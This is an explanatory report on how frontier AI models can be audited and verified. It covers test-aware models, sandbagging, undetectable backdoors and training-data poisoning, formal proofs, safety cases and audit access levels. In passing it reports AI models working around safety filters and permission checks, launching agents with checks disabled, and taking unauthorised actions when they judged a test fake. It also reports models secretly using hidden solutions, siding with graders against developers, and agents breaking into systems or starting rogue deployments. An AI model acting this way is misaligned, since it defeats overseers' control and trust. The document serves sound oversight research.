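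Testers can make sandbagging harder by training the model on similar tasks, which may bring out an ability it was holding back. They can also examine the model's internal activity, as auditors do in games where they search a model for a hidden objective, but this requires access to the weights.

### How far the Volkswagen comparison goes

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that recognised tests, and investigators could find it, read the company's emails and prosecute the people responsible. When an AI model behaves differently in tests, there may be no such code and nobody to prosecute. Developers train models partly on artificial tasks with automatic graders. A model that learns to work out what the grader rewards will often score higher, and it may come to behave well mainly where it detects signs of a grader. Li and colleagues cite work finding that OpenAI's o3 model began to reason about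 how it was being evaluated purely as a result of training to improve its abilities.

This problem also harms honest developers, which gives them a reason to look for it. Whistleblowers are less useful here than they could have been at Volkswagen, because everyone at the company may be unaware that the model has the habit.

Volkswagen's cars were always cleaner in the test than on the road, but a model that recognises a test can behave either better or worse than it otherwise would. In transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 seemed to treat the situation as fake and took an unauthorised action. A person might likewise do things in a video game that they would never do in life. Test results may therefore make such a model look more dangerous than it is.

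Mistaking the real world for a test could be much worse than mistaking a test for the real world. A Volkswagen with emissions-cheating software would only have polluted less if it had mistaken a road for a laboratory, but a model that mistakes a hospital's network for a practice network might attack it. After incidents in cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic added scenarios that measure whether a model does serious harm after convincing itself that nothing is real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely to do such harm than Mythos 5.

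A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't undermine the test if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may point out that it might be in a test, but should act as if the consequences may be real. If a developer could show that a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its test results would count as evidence again, however often it guessed right. The comparison that peralice ran is a small step towards measuring this.

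Measurements from real use are the counterpart of road tests. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models, and found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched other agents with the permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. Such monitoring covers behaviour that comes up in everyday work, but it provides little evidence about catastrophic abilities, because staff seldom ask a model to do something like attack a power station, and it would be dangerous to wait for a criminal to try.

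Testers can also build tests from real conversations by deleting the last reply and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, the conversations still carried traces of the model that wrote the original, and these traces affected how test-like the conversations seemed.

### Why a break-in proves more than a clean result

If a model breaks into a practice network even once, it has the ability to break into that kind of network. The auditor can conclude this without a theory of how the model works, even if the model detected that it was being tested. The auditor only has to check that the break-in was genuine, because the scoring software may have been wrong or the model may have found the answer in the test environment. In coding tasks where the solution was hidden among the files, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the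 user 70.1 per cent of the time.

A model may produce a clean result because it lacks the ability being tested, but there are many other possible explanations, such as a refusal, poor tools or sandbagging. Testers can only rule these out one at a time, and whatever they try, even having a skilled hacker help the model, a critic can suggest something else. Their confidence that the model lacks the ability should therefore grow with the effort they have made to elicit it.

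The version of the model matters as well. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters block many requests to Fable 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 would carry out. A clean result for Fable might show only that the filters worked, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and it relies on filters and restricted access to prevent misuse. It therefore has to show that attackers can't get past the filters, rather than that the models lack the ability. This is still a negative claim, and the company's statement that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" way around the filters means only that its search didn't find one.

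### Behaviour that testing cannot find

Better tests may still seem like the answer, given enough money and ingenuity. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some hidden behaviour is beyond them. They studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as a bank's program for approving or refusing loans. The theorem says that a dishonest trainer can take any such model and produce an altered version with two properties:

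1. Anyone who holds a secret key can change any input very slightly so that the model gives whatever answer they want.
2. Anyone without the key, even if they can query both versions as often as they like, cannot feasibly find a single input on which the two versions differ.

Someone with the key could charge loan applicants to change their requested amount slightly in a way that guarantees approval. The bank could run every test it had the resources to run and find nothing unusual about the model. Even if the bank had examples of altered applications, it couldn't use them to make new ones.

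"Cannot feasibly" means that the search would take an impractical amount of computing, as breaking a good digital signature would. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect it only if no secure scheme remains. It concerns behaviour that somebody planted on purpose, and doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything so well hidden. It is also consistent with the rule of three, because the altered inputs practically never occur by chance. A clean test is therefore still accurate about ordinary use, though it doesn't protect against someone who holds the key.

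The query theorem leaves open whether an auditor could find the backdoor by reading the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some simple training methods, even full access to the weights and training data would not help, but frontier models are trained very differently. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. Kaneko found that if the model can learn the secret trigger from those examples, so can a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked. However, the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has none.

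Kaneko's result is reassuring about outsiders who slip bad data into a developer's training set, but less so about a dishonest developer, which can choose the random numbers used in training or edit the weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training itself. An outsider would supply the random numbers, and the developer would prove that it had run an agreed training program using those numbers. That could work when a company only rents out computing power to run a client's program. They think it is considerably harder when the company also supplies the expertise, as frontier developers do, because the outsider then has no agreed program to check the training against.

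## Formal proofs and safety cases: from checked facts to a claim of safety

Testing covers only the cases somebody tries, whereas a proof can cover every case, including those nobody has thought of. If someone could prove that a model was safe, outsiders would not need to argue about whether 200 attempts were enough or whether the model had recognised the test. They would also have the link from the test result to an acceptable level of risk that part 5 of the example claim requires. So it helps to know what a proof can establish in the best conditions, and how much of that applies to an AI model.

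### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines long, and reading it at ten seconds a line would take more than 23 working years. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct.

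The check was so fast because the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking and rejects any step that does not follow, whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in such a proof, because the checker will make it try again. Readers of Alpöge's proof therefore have to ask whether the checker works and whether the theorem it checked is really the Riemann hypothesis, but not whether Claude understands number theory or whether Anthropic wanted the publicity.

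People have to answer the question about the theorem by reading its formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean compiles the attempt without errors. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of the wrong thing.

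Even a correct statement may not be the one readers have in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

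The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of it from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The hypothesis is that a certain function equals zero only at points on one particular line, apart from some well-known exceptions. Experts had vetted the formal statement, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other theorems have much longer statements. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones.

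Proof checkers can also have bugs. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them, and people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though he had not seen one try it without being told to. He had just written a new checker, along with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. Alpöge's proof passed this checker and several others written by different people in different programming languages.

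Mathematicians outside Anthropic ran many of the checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared the Mathlib files with the official ones to check that nobody had tampered with a definition, and confirmed that they were identical. Both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Relying on the audited company's own product would be a serious weakness in an ordinary audit, but it hardly matters here because Rubinstein published the scripts and dozens of other people compiled the proof and got the same result.

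This leaves very little to trust. A reader still relies on set theory, the experts who vetted the statement, and the computers that ran the checkers, but Anthropic controls none of these. No one has to understand the proof, either. Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers is 265 pages long and depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Regulators might one day be similarly certain that an AI system has some property without knowing why.

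### Proofs about software

The same methods work on computer programs, because a program is a precise mathematical object. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. This kind of kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, its makers finished proving that its code met its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of low-level code worked correctly.

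AI has made such proofs much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude took a few weeks to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

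EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the result, which leave a good deal uncovered:

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points (places where a test passes data to a library) | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips | Versions for the Intel, AMD and Arm chips in most computers and phones |
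| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks built into the code) | Wrong answers that no assertion would catch |
| A mathematical model of the chip and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Differences between this model and real machines |

An image library that turned every photograph upside down could pass, as long as it never crashed. Claude also had to fix bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything, and those proofs don't protect people who still run the old versions. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. Finding those bugs may matter as much to the libraries' users as the proofs do.

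Anthropic and Theorem proved facts about the compiled programs, not the source code that people write. A proof about a compiled program covers whatever the compiler inserted, so it guards against faulty compilers, including deliberately corrupted ones as in Thompson's attack. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for working on compiled programs and describes a proof about one for the x86 chips in most desktop computers and servers.

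Verified software still goes wrong, usually in the parts that the proof assumed were correct. For example, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz-testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The testing found a bug in the Lean runtime, the software that runs programs written in Lean, and the proof did not cover the runtime.

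The specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports such an error in the company Cryspen's library for one of the new post-quantum encryption standards. The formal specification had reportedly computed a different function from the official standard since its first version in August 2024, so a finished proof would have shown that the code matched the wrong function. Instead, Cryspen had told the proof software to assume the match without checking it, while a status file listed that part of the library as verified. This is one side of a public dispute, but anyone can compare the specification with the standard because both are public.

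As AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report this from their work on verifying software in *The proof is in the spec*. The problem is worse for AI models. One line can define what a compression program should do, which is to return the original file when it decompresses, but nobody has a definition like that for a safe chatbot.

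### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024 by David "davidad" Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, sets out the most ambitious plan for proving AI safe. The plan requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof can be probabilistic, showing for instance that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million.

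Suppose an AI controls the gates of a 50-metre-high dam. In the world model, rivers and rain raise the water by at most 3 metres an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 4. The specification requires that the water never go over the top. Every hour, a simple safeguard checks the water level and opens the gates fully if the level is above 45 metres. Otherwise, the AI can set the gates to any position until the next check.

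The proof has two cases. If the level is 45 metres or less at a check, it can rise by at most 3 metres before the next one, so it stays at or below 48. If the level is above 45, the safeguard opens the gates and the water falls by at least 1 metre an hour. The water therefore never rises above 48 metres, however badly the AI behaves. The proof does not depend on how the AI works, so the AI could be a neural network that nobody understands.

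The first objection is that the world may not fit the model. A record storm could raise the water by 6 metres an hour, or a gate could jam, and the dam would overflow even though the proof was still valid. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that for most of the threats people worry about, we have neither good enough models nor good enough data about the current state of the world. Supporters can reply that engineers should use pessimistic ranges rather than best guesses, and that the system should switch to a safe mode when events stop matching the model. This reply is good for a dam, because engineers have measured floods for a long time, but much weaker for a chatbot with a billion users, because no equations describe what people will do with its advice.

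The specification may also leave something out. The rule about the dam does not forbid opening the gates fully, which could flood a village downstream. Dalrymple and colleagues don't need a definition of everything good. Developers could start with a list of particular disasters to rule out, but the list might be incomplete, and some items are hard to define. A specification might forbid a model from helping anyone break into a computer network. Running the same commands is a crime on a stranger's network and a routine security test on one's own, so no rule based only on the model's output can tell them apart.

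Another objection from critics, that proofs about complex AI systems would be too hard to find, is now much weaker. With a safeguard like the one on the dam, nobody has to prove anything about the neural network, and developers can ask an AI to supply a proof with each plan or program it produces. The library proofs show that AI can now write such proofs in bulk. The main remaining obstacles are the world model and the specification, which better provers will not remove.

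### What people can prove about neural networks

A model that answers questions in ordinary language has no obvious equivalent of the dam's safeguard, so one might want to prove something about the network itself. The simplest method calculates the range of values each neuron can output. For example, a neuron might compute 2*x* − *y* and output zero if the result is negative. If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2*x* is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the output is between 0.5 and 1.1. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs. Repeating it for each neuron gives a range for the whole network's output.

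The ranges soon become too wide to be useful, because the method doesn't track how the numbers are related. If a later neuron subtracts this output from itself, the true answer is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. An exact method can treat each neuron being off (outputting zero) and being on as separate cases. With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

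Some algorithms can skip most of the combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used one to check the networks in an experimental system that warns pilots of collisions. Each network had 300 such neurons. They proved, for example, that when another aircraft is directly ahead at certain distances and approaching, most of the networks never indicate that the way is clear. Later tools have handled networks with millions of parameters, but Llama 4 Maverick, the model used to test FlashProve, has 400 billion.

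Language models use a kind of network called a transformer, which is harder to analyse. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved how accurate some tiny transformers were at picking the largest of a few numbers. The better they understood how a transformer worked, the shorter they could make the proof. They also found that small differences between the real network and their explanation of it added up and weakened the result. Gross and Agrawal later worked on the library proofs.

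Proofs might cover much larger networks as AI improves, but somebody would still have to decide what to prove. Researchers can define a small change to an image or an approaching aircraft in numbers, but "gives no real help to a criminal" has no such definition, so even a perfect verifier couldn't check whether a model meets it.

### Safety cases

Other industries with this problem write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine proofs, tests and expert judgement, so it doesn't need a complete mathematical model of the world. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and its nuclear and defence industries also use them.

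In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The example claim is an argument from inability. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for this kind of argument, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start from the ways a model could cause harm through cyberattacks, choose test tasks to stand in for each, and connect the results to the main claim.

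A much simplified case for the example claim might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The main danger is that unskilled criminals will use the model to break into networks | Records of past attacks, interviews with security experts | Another danger may be just as serious, such as skilled attackers working faster |
| 2. A model that cannot break into the practice network would be little help to such criminals | Results from human attackers on the same network | Real targets may be easier, or partial help may be enough |
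| 3. The model cannot break into the practice network | 200 failed attempts and a complete log | The model may not have done its best |
| 4. The remaining risk is acceptable | An estimate of the likely damage, set against the model's benefits | The estimate may be poor, or the people at risk may disagree |

The second step is the weakest. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. Working alone, it would finish the attack only about once in a thousand attempts, so it has an 82 per cent chance of failing all 200 attempts in the test. But it could do about half the work for a criminal who can complete the stages it fails. A developer could strengthen this step by scoring each stage separately, or by running a trial in which novices attempt the attack with and without the model's help.

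The fourth step would be uncertain even if the other three were perfect. The yearly damage from break-ins is roughly

*damage* = *A* × *p* × *D*

where *A* is the number of attempts that criminals make, *p* is the model's chance of success and *D* is the average loss. The test limits only *p*, which 200 clean attempts put below about 1.5 per cent. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year and the average loss is $20,000, the damage is at most $3 million. With a million attempts, it could be $300 million. The same test result is compatible with both figures, and it cannot tell anyone how much damage is too much.

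Writing all this down makes the developer's argument much easier to challenge, because a critic can accept the log and the test results and dispute only step 2. For high-stakes uses, Konrad and colleagues want approval to depend on the weakest required safeguard rather than the average. The same rule suits a safety case, where thorough evidence for step 3 shouldn't make up for a guess in step 2.

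### The Nimrod safety case

A British safety case failed badly long before AI developers began using them. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent review, which the government published in October 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from flaws in the aircraft's design and later changes to it, some of them decades old.

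The Nimrod had a safety case, written between 2001 and 2005 to find dangers like this one. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left over 40 per cent of the hazards open and over 30 per cent unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished. The project team had left much of the job to a junior member and had not supervised him properly. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read BAE's reports.

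Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for more than thirty years. People who already believed this saw the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer that has released ten models without a disaster might easily believe the eleventh is safe for the same reason.

Safety cases can still be useful. Haddon-Cave found that a careful one would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230. He wanted to keep the idea but rename it the "risk case" and make the documents much shorter, so that the people who operate the aircraft could read them and help write them.

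A deeper criticism comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. Having a separate team attack the case would help, provided the team gains nothing from approving it. QinetiQ was formally independent, but Haddon-Cave judged its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

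### When checking becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, had described a similar pattern in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). In his account, auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its systems for checking itself. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want. The audit then reassures everyone, whether or not the underlying work is good. When a disaster exposes a bad audit, people blame the particular auditors and call for more auditing, so nobody has to ask whether auditing works.

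This could happen in AI. An auditor might confirm that the developer has a testing policy, that a committee met and that the right person signed the form. None of this would show that the cyberattack test was any good. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". They want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the ones a company has picked.

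Defenders of auditing reply that bad reviews call for better ones. The Nimrod case partly supports them, since QinetiQ could have seen how many hazards were still open just by reading the reports. Power's critics can also point to the Riemann hypothesis, where thousands of strangers could have exposed a false proof and become famous for it. But that case is unusual because anyone who ran a checker would have found an error in the proof immediately. In a safety case, a careless review and a careful one can end in the same signature, and years may pass before an accident reveals the difference.

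Better review therefore has to include a way to test the reviewers. A regulator could plant faults, as researchers already do to test AI auditors. It could give reviewers a safety case with ten deliberate errors, such as a miscounted result or a hazard marked closed without evidence, and count how many they find. A reviewer who treated the review as a ritual would find few. The method would not measure how well reviewers spot errors that the regulator hadn't thought of.

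### How developers' safety cases have fared

The public record of safety cases for AI is short, and much of it consists of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which are safety cases under another name. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report in which it argued that the risk of its models secretly sabotaging important work was very low but not negligible. METR and an internal team at Anthropic reviewed the report. Both agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and some of the evidence. METR reached much the same conclusions in its reviews of the February and August 2026 reports.

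These reviews were substantive, since METR found real errors and published them. The pattern in the results is harder to interpret. The risk may really have been low, in which case even a flawed argument could reach the right answer, or reviewers may find it easier to criticise a developer's reasoning than to reject its conclusion. The February review is the most worrying for part 5, because the developer's case alone would not have persuaded a competent outsider, who had to supply the missing evidence.

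OpenAI and METR divided the work differently for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR wrote the safety argument itself, using its own tests, and concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways METR had considered. This avoids Leveson's problem of a developer arguing that its own product is safe. But METR could not check everything, and some of the argument's assumptions rested on what OpenAI had told it about the model's training.

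## How much an auditor must see

METR itself wrote the safety argument for GPT-5, but it had to rely on OpenAI for some facts about the model's training. An auditor can check only what the developer lets her see, and developers have reasons, some of them good, to show very little.

### Kinds of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three grades of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model prompts and read its replies, sometimes including the reasoning it writes before it answers. With grey-box access, she can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as its activations (its artificial neurons' numerical outputs) or the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, she can examine all of the internals and train the model further.

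Each grade of access makes new tests possible. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply to a criminal's request with "Sure". By the rule of three, a black-box auditor would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this, whereas an auditor who can see the probabilities needs to ask only once. With white-box access, an auditor could train the model on hacking tasks to bring out an ability it may be holding back. The labels are not standardised. Brundage and colleagues include the model's raw scores for each possible next word in their black-box level, while Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors count the closely related probabilities as grey-box.

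Access to a model is not much use without information about it and time to test it. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer ran its own tests can't tell whether her results contradict the developer's. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, each had less than a week to examine it.

An auditor can use records and interviews to learn about the company as well as the model. The minutes of a release meeting might show that somebody objected to the cyberattack test, and an interview might reveal that managers routinely waive a written rule. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor needs to know who wrote a document and what incentives they had before she can judge how far to believe it.

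According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo also wants outsiders to examine how developers train their models, with access to partly trained versions, the training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo worries that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and then learn to hide them before anyone outside tests it. In one scenario, Apollo found that a late version of an OpenAI model sided with the automatic grader against the developer's wishes 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. Behaviour can therefore change a great deal during training, but in this case the bad behaviour became more common rather than disappearing from view, as Apollo fears it might.

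### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine these kinds of access into grades of audit. Each level includes the access that the levels below it provide:

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Black-box, to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Grey-box, plus samples of training and test logs | White-box, to all models, plus training data | Tamper-evident logs from all the company's systems |
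| Access to the company | Written statements and a few key staff | Safety cases, decision records and staff from several departments | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Short-notice inspections by several independent teams |
| Main methods | The auditor's own tests | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking for sandbagging, and matching the audited model to the one in service | Constant automated monitoring, and reviewing major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation, taking chips apart to look for tampering, and rewards for whistleblowers |
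| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and broken rules in the areas examined | Most concealment, and large undeclared training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that are hard to elicit, and any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample, secret systems and sophisticated fraud | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring tools or chips | New methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
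| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Available | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough guesses, and the dates for the top two levels assume that somebody invests heavily soon. Even several million dollars a year is small compared with the $50 million that a month's head start was worth in the earlier example, so money is probably a smaller obstacle for a large developer than secrecy and staff time.

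An AAL-1 auditor could report that she tested the model for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Her report would sound much like the example claim, but she would be relying on the company's word for most of what she hadn't tested herself. At AAL-2, she would repeat some of the company's tests (part 1 of the claim) and check that the model in service was the one she had examined (part 2). She could say much about undeclared systems (part 3) only at AAL-3, and even then only about large training runs.

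Audits at the two lower levels can find errors but are unlikely to find fraud. An honest company's mistakes are about as likely to be in the records an auditor asks to see as in any others, so a good sample will probably include some of them. A dishonest company can keep its false records out of the sample, or prepare a consistent set of documents for the auditor to read. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the areas she samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving her. The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Financial auditors call this difference the "expectations gap". Publishing the level of each audit could narrow it if readers learn what the levels mean.

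Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would cheat whenever it could. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for such sceptics, including governments that might one day have to verify a US-China agreement. It is supposed to reveal hidden training runs too small to show up in compute accounting, so it depends on secure chips and logging tools that are not yet ready. Some risk would remain, because AAL-4 could not detect entirely new methods of evasion or unknown weaknesses in long-used cryptography.

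### Whether any audit has reached AAL-2

By early December 2026, no auditor appears to have publicly claimed AAL-2 or above for an audit of a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Several later assessments went further in some respects, but their published descriptions don't fully match AAL-2.

The broadest assessment was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined how AI agents might misbehave inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start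 a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered more of each company than AAL-1 requires. However, it assessed a period of only four weeks, and AAL-1 already includes reading a model's reasoning.

METR has also carried out embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first, which took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In the second, the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators could not query the main model involved or directly examine data from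 OpenAI's infrastructure. In October, METR published the results of a third assessment, in which two people spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities.

These assessments found faults that an outsider would have struggled to find by prompting a finished model. But each involved two or three people at most, lasted three weeks or less, and covered one system or one incident. AAL-2 requires months of work, interviews across several departments, and some continuous monitoring. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. That could make an AAL-2 audit possible, depending on the terms.

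### Right about the system, wrong about the company

An auditor can examine a system thoroughly, describe it accurately and still give readers the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The auditor may have examined the company's best-behaved system. A developer usually has many models at once, including unfinished versions, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so even a flawless audit of ChatGPT could have missed them.

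The settings may also change after the audit, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the developer's filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks when the auditor tests it. A month later, customers complain about false alarms, and an engineer relaxes the filter so that it blocks 95 per cent. This change of four percentage points lets through five times as many dangerous requests. Developers can also send some users' requests to a different model, or change which model answers at busy times of day.

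An auditor who tests only the model can miss risks that arise when safe parts are combined. A model might refuse to plan an attack on a hospital but answer ten innocent-looking questions in ten separate chats, whose answers together make up the plan. Software that lets the model use tools for hours at a time could also combine harmless steps into a harmful result. Testing only the model can also lead the auditor to judge the company too harshly, because strong outside controls may keep the risk from a dangerous model low.

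Finally, a developer might protect its public product with passwords, usage limits and filters but leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and think there have probably been other thefts that the public doesn't know about.

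Deeper access to one model does little about these errors. An auditor who has all the public model's weights still knows nothing about the internal one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to consider the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They expect auditors to bring in specialists, partly because a small team that tries to examine everything may do so too superficially.

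*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes AAL-2 and above as the most expansive proposed scope its authors knew of. It adds that nobody had suggested auditing how well the people involved understand their own work. As AI does more of the research, a company could keep perfect records of a training method that none of its staff could explain. An auditor who interviewed those staff would then learn little, however honest they were.

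### Experiments on access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access helps an auditor and whether other resources can replace it. In place of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to do one auditing task. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or probabilities, then its internal layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

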